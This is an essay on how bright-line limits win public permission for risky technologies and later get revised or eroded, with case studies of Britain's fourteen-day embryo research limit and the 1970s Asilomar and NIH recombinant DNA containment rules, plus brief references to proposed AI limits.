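# How bright lines win public permission for risky technologies, and how they later give way

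## What a bright line is and what is claimed about it

A bright line is a limit stated so plainly that two observers would agree whether someone has crossed it. Scientists, companies and governments have often used such limits to settle disputes over technologies that frighten people. Those who want to continue the work accept a limit, such as a maximum number of days for growing a human embryo in a dish, a grade of laboratory precautions, or a ban on genetic changes that children would inherit. Those who might have stopped the work then let it continue. A common suspicion is that these limits last about as long as the threat of a ban. The usual reply is that a limit set in ignorance should move as knowledge grows. Developers and governments now face the same dispute over artificial intelligence, for which people have proposed several bright lines.

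### Rules, standards and the misfit between them and their purpose

The phrase "bright line" comes from law. Coenen (2014), in *Rules Against Rulification*, writes that the US Supreme Court must often choose between "bright-line rules" and "open-ended standards". A standard, such as "drive with care", requires judgement in each case. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, imagines a police officer who may ticket everyone driving faster than 55 miles per hour and nobody else. The officer has to find out how fast a car was going, but has no say over what speed is unlawful or which speeders to excuse. If the officer were told instead to "ensure safe driving", nearly everything would be up to the officer. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, says that a rule is given its content before people act, while a standard is given its content afterwards. A driver told to "drive with care"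 may not learn what care required until a judge decides after a crash.

The speed limit of 55 is meant to keep dangerous driving off the road, and it uses speed as a proxy for danger because speed is easy to measure. Lawyers call the rule over-inclusive when it forbids driving 60 on an empty, dry road at noon, which endangers almost no one. They call it under-inclusive when it allows driving 50 in thick fog, which may kill somebody. Raising the limit to 65 does not help, since there will still be harmless drivers just above it and dangerous ones below it. Any limit on a measurable feature has this problem unless the feature is itself the harm. Schauer adds that even a rule that fits its purpose perfectly may later misfit in some circumstance nobody could have imagined when writing it. Limits on research seem especially exposed to this, because researchers keep making things the drafters had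 no word for.

The reason not to make exceptions is that, for Schauer, a rule exists only insofar as people follow its terms even when the result does not serve the rule's purpose. An officer who lets every safe speeder go is applying a standard and treating the posted limit as a rule of thumb. In a review of Schauer's work, DeCew takes him to imply that ill-fitting rules are not defective, though a counterexample does raise the question of whether to keep or revise them. Practically every line forbids some harmless cases, so a scientist who points to a harmless experiment on the forbidden side needs further argument to justify moving the line.

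In practice, a decision-maker can take a position in between, judging each case afresh but counting the value of having a rule as one consideration. Schauer treats the whole matter as a continuum. He also notes that admitting a guide dog to a restaurant despite a "no dogs allowed" sign looks like a modest step, while applying the sign to bears and pigs looks like a claim to new authority. He warns that this appearance rests on a particular view of which official mistakes are worse. But if officials share that view, they will find it easier to exempt harmless cases from a limit than to extend it to new dangers, and a line they adjust case by case will tend to loosen.

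### What sharpness offers in return

The plainest benefit is cheap checking. An inspector can count days or read a speedometer without forming an opinion of anyone's prudence.

Checking also makes promises possible. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, remarks that textbooks list a "right" to be sued among the privileges of corporations. It is a privilege because nobody would lend money to a corporation that could not be sued. But outsiders can hold someone to a promise only if they can see whether it was kept, and often they can't. If a country agrees to stimulate exports "as much as possible", no one can measure compliance. The parties may therefore have to base their agreement on something observable instead of what they care about, with an arbitrary cut-off where performance is a matter of degree. Schelling gives an example from 1950, when the agency running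 the Marshall Plan announced that it would reward countries with sound policies by giving them larger allotments. The promise was not believable because the agency had not fixed the base figures, so nobody could have told afterwards whether a country had received a bonus.

A sharp line also gives people a focal point, an option each chooses because they expect the others to choose it. Schelling tested the idea on what he called an unscientific sample. In one puzzle, two commanders who could not communicate each had to choose a line on a map for their troops to occupy. If the lines overlapped or left a gap, there would be a battle. Of the 22 people playing one commander, 14 drew the line exactly along a river. Across both sides, 15 players chose something else, and they drew 14 different lines. Only one of the 56 possible pairings of opponents among them would have avoided a battle.

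Schelling thought the same thing happens when people can talk. A negotiator who retreats from a demand of 60 per cent can hold firm at 50, but if he retreats to 49, the other side expects him to keep retreating. A stopping place like 50 holds because there is no obvious answer to the question "If not here, where?" He thought this was why the armies of the Second World War could keep to "no gas" with hardly any negotiation, whereas "some gas" would have needed agreement on how much, where and against whom. So the exact position of a line can be arbitrary even though the reasons for having one there are not, because the neighbouring positions would be harder to defend.

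A conspicuous stopping place can also protect people against themselves. If each small concession is likely to make the next one look reasonable, they can choose the place in advance and pledge to defend it, which is sometimes called a "Schelling fence". Such a fence could also win over opponents. Eugene Volokh, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Reacting to the Possibility of Slippage*, points out that some people who support a measure in principle will oppose it because they fear what it will lead to. A believable line between the measure and what they fear could remove that reason for opposing it.

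Schelling thought sharp thresholds were sometimes unwise. When an act naturally consists of a series of steps, he advised against threatening to punish only one critical degree of it. Such a bright line does little to stop the other party from approaching it in increments, none dramatic enough to trigger the response. A modest penalty for each step may be more credible.

### Permission, and what can happen to a line afterwards

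Permission means that those in power seriously consider a ban, statute or funding cut, then decide against it or lift it on the understanding that someone will keep to a line. Four things can then happen to the line, and a hypothetical example shows how they differ.

Suppose a company wants to grow an engineered yeast in a town where people fear that a spill would reach their wells. The council has a by-law ready to forbid the work. The company promises to keep no more than 100 litres in any tank, an amount that would soak into the ground before reaching the wells. The council then shelves the by-law, which gives the company permission to go ahead.

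- One night, with the undertaking still in force, the company fills a tank to 150 litres. This is a breach, a plain crossing of a line that still binds.
- Tests show that the yeast dies within minutes in well water, and the council votes in open session to raise the limit to 1,000 litres. This is revision: those entitled to change the line do so openly, because the worry behind it has an answer.
- Nobody has run any tests, but the council raises the limit because a rival town allows bigger tanks, or it quietly stops sending the inspector. This is erosion. The line loses force and the worry is where it was.
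- The company joins ten tanks with open pipes and persuades the town clerk that "tank" means a single vessel. A thousand litres can now spill at once, although every figure in the undertaking is the same. This is redefinition, a change in what the words cover that puts a once forbidden act outside them.

The categories can overlap. The piped tanks are a case of erosion as well as redefinition, since the wells are no safer than before. A change of wording that followed good tests, however, could be part of an honest revision. A breach that the council punishes may leave the line as strong as ever. Correct procedure is not enough to make a change a revision, since the council that copied its rival may also have voted in open session.

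Most of the difficulty is in deciding whether a worry has been "answered". If some townspeople objected to engineering living things at all, no test on well water answers them, and the same vote is revision with respect to one worry and erosion with respect to another. Sorting real cases requires knowing what people said they feared when they gave permission, which may differ from what the developers later remember. Familiarity alone is also hard to classify, because the town can learn something from thirty years without a spill about how often tanks leak, but not about what a leak would do.

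### The claim in four premises

The claim is that developers of risky technologies win permission with bright lines that later erode. It holds in a given case only if four things are true.

1. Restriction was a live threat. Evidence against this would be a record that contains alarmed newspaper articles but no bill, vote or funding decision by a body with the power to act.
2. Someone offered or accepted a line. This fails if the limit appeared only after the danger of restriction had passed, or if the parties agreed on something vaguer than a line.
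3. Those in power withheld the restriction partly because of the line. This fails if the bill had already stalled for other reasons (an election, say, or lobbying), and it looks doubtful if similar countries with no line also held back.
4. The line later lost force although nobody had answered the original worry. This fails if the line still binds, or if the change followed evidence that met the worry.

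American research on human embryonic stem cells shows why the second premise needs checking. *CRISPR Democracy* (Sheila Jasanoff, Krishanu Saha and Benjamin Hurlbut, Issues in Science and Technology, 2015) recounts how the US National Academies issued guidelines that went well beyond what Congress required, including a new oversight committee at each institution doing the work. The paper describes this as what it took to avoid congressional oversight. That may well be right, but a committee that reviews proposals one by one is much closer to a standard than to a bright line.

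The third premise is the hardest to establish, because it concerns what would have happened without the line. A legislator's statement at the time that the line was the reason for holding back is good evidence, while a scientist's recollection decades later that self-restraint kept the politicians away is weaker, because the scientist is an interested party. The claim can be true even if nobody acted in bad faith, since people can offer a limit sincerely and their successors can let it go. Testing the fourth premise requires including lines that held, because anyone who collects only lines that gave way will find it true every time.

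### Protecting the public or protecting the profession

Sociologists of science have given a reason to expect the pattern. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) coined "boundary-work" for the way scientists credit science with selected characteristics to distinguish it from other activities. He argued that they do this when they want to expand into territory that other professions claim, keep rivals out, or protect their autonomy by placing the blame for bad consequences elsewhere.

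His example of the last comes from 1982. The Reagan administration feared that open scientific communication was helping the Soviet military, and that August the Defense Department blocked about 150 of the 626 papers due at a meeting of optical engineers in San Diego. A National Academy of Sciences panel responded by separating basic research at universities from its technological uses. It concluded that the leaks came overwhelmingly from the technological uses and that university research should stay free of restrictions. But Gieryn observed that the panel blurred this boundary when it wanted to remind legislators why science deserved money, by stressing how much technology owed to basic research. He left open whether the panel was right about national security. He also noted that the tactic does not always work, since by early 1983 the administration was reviewing how to control the publication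 of sensitive papers.

Gieryn's boundary between science and everything else is different from a limit on what scientists may do, but the two are connected because whoever writes the limit also tends to decide what the danger is and who is competent to judge it. Jasanoff and her co-authors make this complaint in Issues in Science and Technology about the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists drew up safety rules for recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms). They argue that experts first narrow the question to the risks they know best, and the public then has to defer to them. Schelling had noticed something similar in ordinary bargaining, where much of the skill lies in framing the problem so that one outcome already looks obvious when formal talks begin.

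Jasanoff (1987), in *Contested boundaries in policy-relevant science*, studied American disputes over regulating carcinogens and found that scientists, public officials and interest groups all used the language of boundaries to claim the right to interpret the evidence. If everyone draws lines to their own advantage, the fact that a line suits the person proposing it is weak evidence about whether it is a good one.

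On the rival view, these lines are provisional safety rules. People who know little about a hazard set a cautious limit, learn from working within it, and relax it if the hazard turns out smaller than they feared, so loosening the limit counts as success. Paul Berg, one of Asilomar's chief organisers, wrote in 2008 that the meeting had let geneticists "push research to its limits without endangering public health". Jasanoff and her colleagues also want provisional rules, but more demanding ones that let the public reopen the original question and possibly refuse a technology altogether.

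Both accounts can be true of the same line, since a limit can protect the public and the profession at once, but they predict different histories. A provisional safety rule should change soon after relevant evidence arrives, and should sometimes get stricter. A line that mainly serves to keep legislators away should loosen once they lose interest or once research reaches the limit, whatever the evidence shows. The cases that can test this are embryo research, recombinant DNA and human gene editing; the lines that have held against nuclear use, biological weapons and human cloning; and, for AI, safety levels, a ban on self-copying systems, human control of weapons and restrictions on releasing model weights.

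## The fourteen-day limit on embryo research and how lines are chosen

British law makes it a crime to keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days. The limit comes from a committee that the government set up in 1982, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock. Four years earlier, Louise Brown had become the first baby born through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. The committee published the Warnock Report in 1984, and Parliament based the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 on it. Over a dozen countries have put the same limit into law, according to Cavaliere's *A 14-day limit for bioethics*.

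### Why fourteen

*Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report* (Franklin, 2019) examines committee papers that became public in 2016. The committee spent its whole meeting on 9 November 1983 on embryo research, starting with a tally of letters. Eight correspondents supported IVF, 123 opposed IVF or surrogacy, and 284 objected to experiments on embryos. Only a small minority of the sixteen members wanted a ban, but a briefing paper warned that the public would accept research only "within certain clearly defined limits". Warnock had told the committee's staff that she personally had no objection to experiments at any stage, but the committee's secretary, Jenny Croft, thought Warnock recognised that public feeling required a cut-off. The committee therefore saw the need for a line before it had worked out reasons for where to put it.

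The briefing paper listed three candidate limits: five to six days, when the embryo begins to implant in the womb; eleven to twelve days, when implantation ends; and fourteen days. A Home Office chief inspector had suggested twenty days. The paper cautioned against setting the limit at the longest time embryos could survive in a dish. Supporters of a cut-off often reasoned that way, but "a breakthrough in technology" could then overturn the rationale. Croft said in a 2008 interview that the position collapses "when some clever person manages to keep them going for twenty-one" days.

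In December the members settled on fourteen days, after some said scientists widely regarded it as reasonable. The number predated their decision and may already have been something of a focal point. Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025), a briefing from an independent British ethics body, traces the rule to the Warnock Report and to a 1979 report by a US government advisory board.

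### A natural break, a moral argument and a number anyone can count

A line can be based on a sharp natural change, a moral argument, or a convention that people adopt because it is easy to check. The fourteen-day limit drew on all three, and they support it to different degrees.

The primitive streak marks the natural break in the embryo's development. Most cells of the very early embryo form the placenta and membranes. Only a small cluster, which flattens into a disc, develops into the fetus. At about fourteen days a streak appears at one end of the disc, and the embryo starts to organise itself around a basic body plan. Until then the disc may form no streak, one, or two, which can mean identical twins. Anne McLaren, the committee's senior biologist, explained this to the other members.

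The moral argument is that if an embryo could still become twins, it is hard to say that it is already one particular person, so destroying it may be less serious. Croft recalled that this argument persuaded most of the committee. The step from biology to ethics is open to dispute, because something that might become two people is not obviously worth less than something that will become one. Croft herself said that "there isn't really a point at which the embryo becomes special". The committee also considered sentience, the ability to feel pain, which supports a limit but would have allowed a later one.

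Warnock wanted a limit set in days because she expected people to argue about biology. A limit based on a developmental point "would be disputable", she told Franklin in 2008, since another scientist could always find a more important one. In a 2017 article she added that a researcher accused of keeping an embryo too long might claim it was developing unusually slowly, and each case would then need an expert investigation. "But everyone can count up to 14," she wrote. Proposals to regulate AI models by the amount of computing used to train them are also appealing because the limit is easy to check. Warnock partly agreed with critics who called the number 14 arbitrary. The committee had not chosen it at random, she said, but it could have been a different number, "though not very greatly different".

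Biology therefore suggested an approximate limit, and counting days made it exact. The 1990 Act also kept the primitive streak as a marker. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), the regulator that the Act created, gives the rule as 14 days or the appearance of the streak, if earlier. An early streak can therefore shorten the permitted time, but a late one, as in Warnock's slow embryo, cannot extend it.

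### What the limit permitted, and whom it satisfied

In February 1985, months after the report came out, the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill from the MP Enoch Powell that would have banned all experiments on IVF embryos. Hammond-Browning (2015), in *Ethics, Embryos, and Evidence*, takes the vote as a sign that a large part of society, or at least its representatives, found the committee's proposals abhorrent.

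The vote also complicates the idea that the line won permission, because MPs backed a ban even though the fourteen-day proposal was already public. Powell's bill never became law, and by 1990 Parliament had come to support allowing the research. Hammond-Browning, drawing on the sociologist Michael Mulkay's history of the debate, attributes this change to scientists presenting a united front while their religious opponents fragmented. The limit was also introduced alongside a licensing authority and criminal penalties. Warnock thought that Parliament would never have allowed the research if the ideas had come from scientists alone, and that it took an independent committee with many lay members. The 1983 briefing paper is good evidence that the people drafting the rules thought a clear limit was necessary to win permission, but it is harder to tell whether the limit changed many votes.

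The permission turned out to be broad, and other rules loosened while the fourteen-day limit stayed the same. In a 2024 speech, *HFEA Chief Executive, Peter Thompson, on the special status of the embryo*, Thompson described "Warnock's essential bargain" as letting scientists and clinicians work so long as the state regulated them tightly. Under that bargain, the HFEA later approved taking stem cells from spare IVF embryos, making cloned embryos for research, and using animal eggs to reprogramme human cells. Parliament also let clinics store embryos for longer, up to 55 years.

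The fourteen-day limit did not satisfy everyone, even on the committee, where seven of the sixteen members dissented over some aspect of embryo research. Anyone who believed an embryo is sacred from fertilisation gained nothing from a rule that allowed its destruction on day thirteen. The limit could reassure only the people in between, who liked the idea of IVF babies but felt uneasy about experiments without being able to say exactly why.

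Opponents also objected to the vocabulary. The committee had agreed at the outset that "embryo" would cover everything from fertilisation to the eighth week. Franklin found that a bracketed sentence in an autumn 1983 briefing paper later introduced a "pre-embryonic period" and kept "the embryo proper" for the cells that become the fetus. Between 1984 and 1990 bishops, MPs, anti-abortion campaigners and some scientists attacked what people had come to call the "pre-embryo". The biology was sound, since these cells do have a different fate from the others. But someone who hears that research stops before the embryo exists may conclude that there is nothing left to object to, and the biology does not establish that moral conclusion. The change of wording resembles redefinition, except that it came before the line and made the line easier to draw. Franklin is more forgiving, and argues that critics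 who call the distinction spurious miss that laws need some arbitrariness, because they must be changeable to last.

### A limit nobody could reach

When the committee chose fourteen days, no laboratory could keep a human embryo alive for more than five or six. Warnock wrote that nobody passed nine days until 2016, and that most embryos had lasted only three to five. Applying for licences and keeping records was a real burden on researchers, but the fourteen-day limit itself didn't prevent any work they were able to do. In 2016 teams at the University of Cambridge and Rockefeller University reported that they had grown embryos for about 13 days and had stopped to stay within the limit.

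Compliance with a limit shows restraint only if people could have exceeded it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, a set of comments from December 2026, the ethicist Anna Smajdor observes that the fourteen-day rule had "little if any effect" on scientists' freedom, and that they began asking for an extension once going further seemed feasible. She wonders whether the rule was ever a moral constraint, or only a symbol of what the public would accept. Warnock had granted her opponents much of this in 2017. She admitted that they could now argue, though not prove, that the rule had stayed intact only because no researcher had the technique to break it.

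The fourteen-day limit has now been tested for ten years. In a June 2026 briefing for Parliament, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics reported that researchers were now destroying embryos at fourteen days because of the law rather than technical constraints. This is modest evidence that scientists will obey the limit when it restricts their work, but it doesn't show that the limit will stay where it is.

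Researchers can now also get round the limit by growing structures from stem cells that mimic an early embryo. The day count does not apply to these models because the Act does not clearly cover them. The Council wants Parliament to state that they are legally distinct from embryos and to give them their own prohibitions, including a ban on implanting them for reproduction. It says that treating them as embryos has effectively halted the research in Australia. Using these models does not involve redefining "embryo", but if they become very like embryos, the limit could protect less and less of what people cared about without anyone changing or breaking it.

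### From fourteen days to thirty

The profession was the first to formally loosen the limit. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines are influential but not legally binding, removed the culture of embryos beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited activities, BBC Science Focus reported. The society replaced the bright line with a standard, under which proposals are reviewed case by case. Researchers in countries with a statutory limit still had to obey the law.

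In November 2024 the HFEA's board decided to recommend that Parliament extend the limit. It saw good arguments for allowing research up to 28 days, the figure the Health Council of the Netherlands had reached in 2023. Thompson argued in his speech that work after day 14 would give different insights, so researchers need not learn everything they can from the earlier period first. He also argued that, since embryo research is lawful, it is ethical to learn as much as possible from each embryo. To go beyond day 14, every applicant would have to convince a licence committee that the project needed a particular number of days.

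The proposed limit is 28 days because from about that age researchers can study tissue that women donate after a miscarriage or termination. Embryologists call the two weeks before then a "black box". But this gap in scientists' knowledge gives no one else a reason to stop at day 28. A 2025 proposal in *Nature* by De Los Angeles and colleagues offered a biological marker more like the primitive streak. According to extracts in *Human embryo research*, a page on the news aggregator Briefly, they pointed to the closure of the neural tube, the structure along the embryo's back that becomes the central nervous system. The closure is visible, and they said the research it would allow would take place before neurons and sensations arise.

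On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026) finished its own review and recommended a maximum of 30 days, with a specific limit for each project going beyond 14 as an enforceable condition of its licence. It chose 30 partly because this gives researchers more scope to study the closure of the neural tube, the same event that marks the stopping point in the *Nature* proposal. Schelling's question, "If not here, where?", had a fairly good answer at fourteen days. It has a weaker one now that the candidates are 28 and 30, and the biology that was supposed to distinguish them can be used as a reason either to stop or to continue.

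None of these proposals had changed British law by December 2026, when the limit was still fourteen days. Answering for the health department in the House of Lords in July 2025, Merron (2025) said it had "no current plans" to extend the limit (*Human Embryo Experiments*). Any extension would require Parliament to amend the Act.

### What the public thinks

Opinion on the limit depends heavily on who is asked. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a 2017 YouGov poll of 1,740 people for the BBC found that 48 per cent favoured extending the limit to 28 days, 19 per cent wanted to keep the current limit, 10 per cent wanted a total ban and 23 per cent did not know.

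In a 2023 exercise, 70 people who broadly reflected the UK population spent 15 hours on the subject and met scientists, ethicists, policy makers and people with personal experience such as donating embryos. BBC Science Focus reported that most supported extending the limit or changing it in some way, provided that regulation stayed strong. They also worried that looser rules might lead to genetically engineered humans, which is a separate dispute with its own line. The Nuffield Council held a Citizens' Summit of 110 people for its review and also spoke with groups that medical research often leaves out.

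People who write in without an invitation give a very different answer. The campaign group Right To Life UK reports that when the HFEA consulted on a quicker parliamentary procedure for future amendments to embryology law, 4,429 of the 4,563 members of the public who responded, or 97 per cent, opposed it. The question was not about extending the limit, although its preamble mentioned the case for 28 days. The letters sent to Warnock in 1983 followed much the same pattern. Self-selected replies are weak evidence of what the average citizen thinks, but they show that the opposition is still organised.

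In the Science Media Centre's collection, Smajdor argues that participants in the deliberative exercises learn about the benefits of longer research from scientists, who stand to gain most directly from an extension. She recalls that researchers once promised cures from embryonic stem cells, and says those promises now look exaggerated. Right To Life UK complains, in pharmaphorum's *UK report calls for extension to embryo research time limit* (2026), that the summit never put scrapping the current limit to a vote. Together, the studies suggest that many people would accept a longer limit if they trusted the regulator, but they are weaker evidence that people would have asked for one.

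### Revision or erosion

Warnock believed the scientists who told her that even two or three more days could reveal a surprising amount. For political reasons, she still wanted to keep the rule, at least for a time, though she said she was "not particularly proud" of her timidity. In 1990 opponents had predicted that any day limit would soon lose its force, and moving it almost as soon as it began to restrict research would let them claim they had been right. She thought only "a fixed and invariable obstacle" could block a slippery slope, and feared that reopening the Act might put everything since 1990 at risk.

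The opposing view is that people who set a convention may change it. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics reports the suggestion that the limit is a regulatory "fence", where people pause, assess what has changed and decide whether to go on. This is nearly the reverse of a Schelling fence, which people commit in advance not to reconsider when they reach it. The 1990 Act is compatible with either reading. Nobody promised that the fourteen-day limit would be permanent, but it surely reassured people partly because they had the impression that scientists would stop there.

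The convention argument shows that Parliament, which set the limit, may change it. It does much less to show that anyone has answered the original worries. It also stretches Warnock's concession rather far, because she said the number could not have been very greatly different, and thirty days is more than twice fourteen.

Some of the worries behind the limit have been answered better than others. The 28-day proposals respect the fear that embryos might feel pain, since they aim to stop before sensation is possible. Ten years of destroying embryos on time partly answers the fear that scientists would ignore any limit. But no discovery since 1984 has weakened the argument for stopping because a definite individual has appeared by day fourteen. An embryo on day 20 is still past that point. Thompson replaces the committee's argument rather than answering it. He says that longer research is consistent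 with the embryo's special status, which he bases on its potential to become a person. An embryo has that potential on day 2 as much as on day 20, so this justifies taking care at every stage without favouring any particular day.

Pressure to move the limit grew as soon as research reached it. That timing is weaker evidence than it seems that the limit was only ever there to keep legislators away, because even scientists with honest motives have little reason to reopen a limit that is not stopping them. In 2016 it became clear that longer culture might be possible, so the limit now stood in the way of that research, though the reasons for it were as strong as before. Not everyone rushed to change it. After a workshop in 2017, the Nuffield Council saw no significant grounds for expecting rapid progress from longer culture.

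The line has not eroded in British law, where it still binds and has not been moved. The stem cell society's change is closer to erosion, because the society gave up a fixed limit when the main change had been in what researchers could do. A vote in Parliament for thirty days would be a revision with respect to the concerns about pain and lawless scientists. It would be erosion with respect to individuality, though by an open and proper procedure, unless MPs were prepared to say that the committee's argument about twins had always been a poor reason for a limit. They might well be right, and Croft seems to have half thought so at the time.

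## Containment levels for recombinant DNA and the permission they won

The limits that American biologists accepted on gene splicing in the 1970s substantially restricted their research from the start, because laboratories were ready to do the experiments that the limits ruled out. The fourteen-day limit, by contrast, barely restricted embryo research for its first three decades.

To make recombinant DNA, researchers cut DNA from different organisms with restriction enzymes, proteins that cut at particular sites and can leave ends that stick to other DNA cut the same way. They splice a foreign gene into a vector, a virus or a small ring of bacterial DNA called a plasmid, which can enter a cell and multiply there. They then put the vector into a host, usually the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which divides into a large population, or clone, that carries the gene. In 1976, the National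 Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of American biomedical research, reported in its *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* that researchers had already moved genes from toads and fruit flies into *E. coli* and could probably do the same with any gene from any organism.

### The experiment Paul Berg put off

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, wanted to find out whether a virus could carry a foreign gene into animal cells. He planned to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and also to put the hybrid into *E. coli*. In June 1971 his graduate student Janet Mertz described the work at a Cold Spring Harbor workshop, and Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recounts that Pollack told Berg to use a carrier that could not grow "in a bug that grows in your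 gut". Fredrickson directed NIH from 1975 to 1981 and took part in much of the history he describes.

The feared accident would begin with a laboratory worker swallowing some of the bacteria, perhaps while sucking liquid into a pipette by mouth, which was common practice. The bacteria would survive in the gut, or pass the virus's genes to bacteria already living there. Other people would pick them up, and some would develop cancer, possibly many years later. Nobody had shown that this could happen, and there was some evidence against the last step. Early polio vaccine had contained SV40, and the available data on the several million people who received it suggested no change in the rate or type of cancer.

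Berg asked colleagues what they thought. Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, later remembered Berg admitting that some of them saw a line in manipulating genes that nobody should cross until they knew more. That autumn Berg put off the *E. coli* step.

In 1972 Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco isolated the restriction enzyme EcoRI, and Mertz discovered that it left sticky ends, which made splicing easy. After Boyer told a conference in June 1973 what the enzyme could do, the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the danger. The Academy turned to Berg, who gathered a small committee in April 1974. Norton Zinder, a member, said that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments.

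In July 1974 a group of biologists asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One was making plasmids that would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins they did not already have. The other was joining DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other viruses. The request had no legal force, but French officials applied the same pause when they reviewed grants that summer.

### Bargaining at Asilomar

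The committee had also called for an international meeting, which took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. Berg decided the final guest list. Fredrickson counted about 90 Americans and 60 people from twelve other countries, drawn from the elite of molecular biology. Nobody attended on behalf of an organisation. Sixteen reporters could attend if they published nothing until the meeting ended. David Baltimore opened the meeting by telling the participants that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

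Each group of specialists suspected that outsiders would restrict its work. A panel on plasmids proposed a long and cautious classification of experiments. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics, asked its members to raise their hands if they had experience with the organisms that cause them, and they admitted they had too little. A panel on animal viruses thought the existing rules for cancer viruses were almost sufficient, and only Lewis dissented. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, called for ending the pause without imposing strict categories, and Maxine Singer of NIH asked him what had changed in six months.

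Discussion had centred on physical containment, meaning cabinets, air locks and sealed rooms, but the best-equipped laboratories were scarce. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, promoted biological containment, in which researchers weaken the bacteria and vectors so much that they die outside the laboratory. The idea was not entirely new, but both people who wanted strict safety measures and people who wanted to get back to work could support it. Some of the virus specialists worked late that night and had designed a safer vector on paper by morning.

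On the third day participants received an open letter from Science for the People, a group that campaigned for public control of science. The signers, themselves molecular biologists and bacterial geneticists, did not believe their profession capable of "wisely regulating this development alone", and they wanted the pause to continue until the public had a part in the decision. The conference never formally discussed the letter.

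The scientists paid more attention to a panel of lawyers that evening. Alexander Capron told them that the public would insist on a say, and that "the public" meant government and the law. Roger Dworkin explained negligence, strict liability and workers' compensation, and said that even the secretary of labor might have final authority over their rules. According to Fredrickson, this made the scientists more determined to unite and show that they could finish what they had begun. The organising committee spent the night drafting a statement.

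Berg had until noon the next day to get the statement approved. Brenner forced an early vote on the sentence "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over", and participants overwhelmingly supported it. They agreed much less on the details. Some tried to amend the definitions of hazard from the floor, and one protested that the organisers had "prostituted" his group's careful report. As the lunch bell rang, Berg asked for a show of hands on the whole text as a provisional statement. Stanley Cohen, Boyer's collaborator, objected that he could not support something without seeing the wording.

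Four or five people voted against the statement, including Cohen, Watson and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who had worried about the recommendations "crystallizing into legislation". Anderson voted in favour because he had not had time to consider all the issues and could not be completely negative. The lopsided vote is therefore better evidence that the participants wanted to leave with an agreement than that they believed in its categories. The next day a new NIH advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

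### The grid of 1976

*Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the principle that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. NIH's committee spent the rest of the year turning this principle into detailed guidelines, which NIH issued on 23 June 1976. The guidelines gave each permitted experiment two containment grades, one for the laboratory and one for the organism.

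The physical levels ran from P1 to P4, a scheme that AI companies have since borrowed for their own safety rules.

- **P1** was an ordinary laboratory with open benches and good habits. Researchers could still pipette by mouth, though NIH preferred that they didn't.
- **P2** added a ban on mouth pipetting, restricted entry during experiments, and safety cabinets for work that produced a lot of spray.
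- **P3** required a separate area with controlled entry and air flowing inward from the corridor. Researchers had to handle open vessels inside cabinets.
- **P4** was a sealed facility of the kind built for the most dangerous germs, with air locks, closed glove cabinets and a shower for everyone leaving.

The main biological containment levels applied to K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that had lived in laboratories since the 1920s and does not usually settle in a healthy gut. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) explains how the levels differed.

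- **EK1** meant ordinary K-12 with vectors that were unlikely to spread to other bacteria.
- **EK2** meant a host or vector that researchers had weakened further, for instance so that it needed special nutrients or died in bile. Laboratory tests had to show that genes on the vector would almost never survive outside special laboratory conditions. The limit was one in 100 million.
- **EK3** meant an EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals, including humans or other primates, and in other relevant environments.

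NIH banned some experiments at every containment level for the time being. Researchers could not clone DNA from the more dangerous disease organisms or certain cancer viruses, or clone genes for powerful toxins such as botulinum or snake venom. They could not make plant diseases more virulent, or give microbes a drug resistance they would not acquire naturally if this might make a useful drug less effective. They could not release any recombinant organism into the environment, and they needed special approval to grow more than 10 litres of a culture known to make a harmful product.

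A biologist who wanted to clone monkey DNA in *E. coli* usually began with a "shotgun" experiment, which meant cutting up all the animal's DNA, inserting the fragments into bacteria and searching for the one that carried the wanted gene. The biologist would not know what the other fragments contained. Monkey tissue might harbour viruses that infect people, and monkey genes might have harmful effects in the human body, so NIH put this experiment in the strictest permitted class. NIH required less containment as the biologist learned more about the DNA.

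| What the biologist clones | Required containment |
|---|---|
| Fragments of all the DNA from adult tissue | P3 with EK3, or P4 with EK2 |
| Fragments of all the DNA from uncontaminated embryonic tissue or germ cells, which are less likely to carry viruses | P3 with EK2 |
| One segment, 99 per cent pure and free of harmful genes | One step lower than for the fragments, for example P3 with EK2 for adult tissue |
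| A rigorously characterised clone, free of harmful genes | P2 with EK1 |

Although the first row listed a choice, the biologist needed a P4 laboratory, because nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval by January 1977. There were very few P4 laboratories. For the same experiment, Berg and colleagues had asked for a moderate-risk laboratory and a weakened host, which is roughly P3 with EK2. NIH had therefore made the rule stricter, although members of Science for the People had attacked one of its 1975 drafts as a retreat. NIH still described the hazards as speculative, so it probably tightened the rule more out of caution and public pressure than because of any discovery.

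Much of this grid consisted of bright lines, since two inspectors would agree on whether DNA came from a monkey or whether a laboratory had air locks. The rules for moving down the grid were closer to a standard. NIH conceded in a footnote that the terms "characterized" and "free of harmful genes" were "unavoidably vague", and it required its own approval before anyone lowered the precautions for a clone on those grounds.

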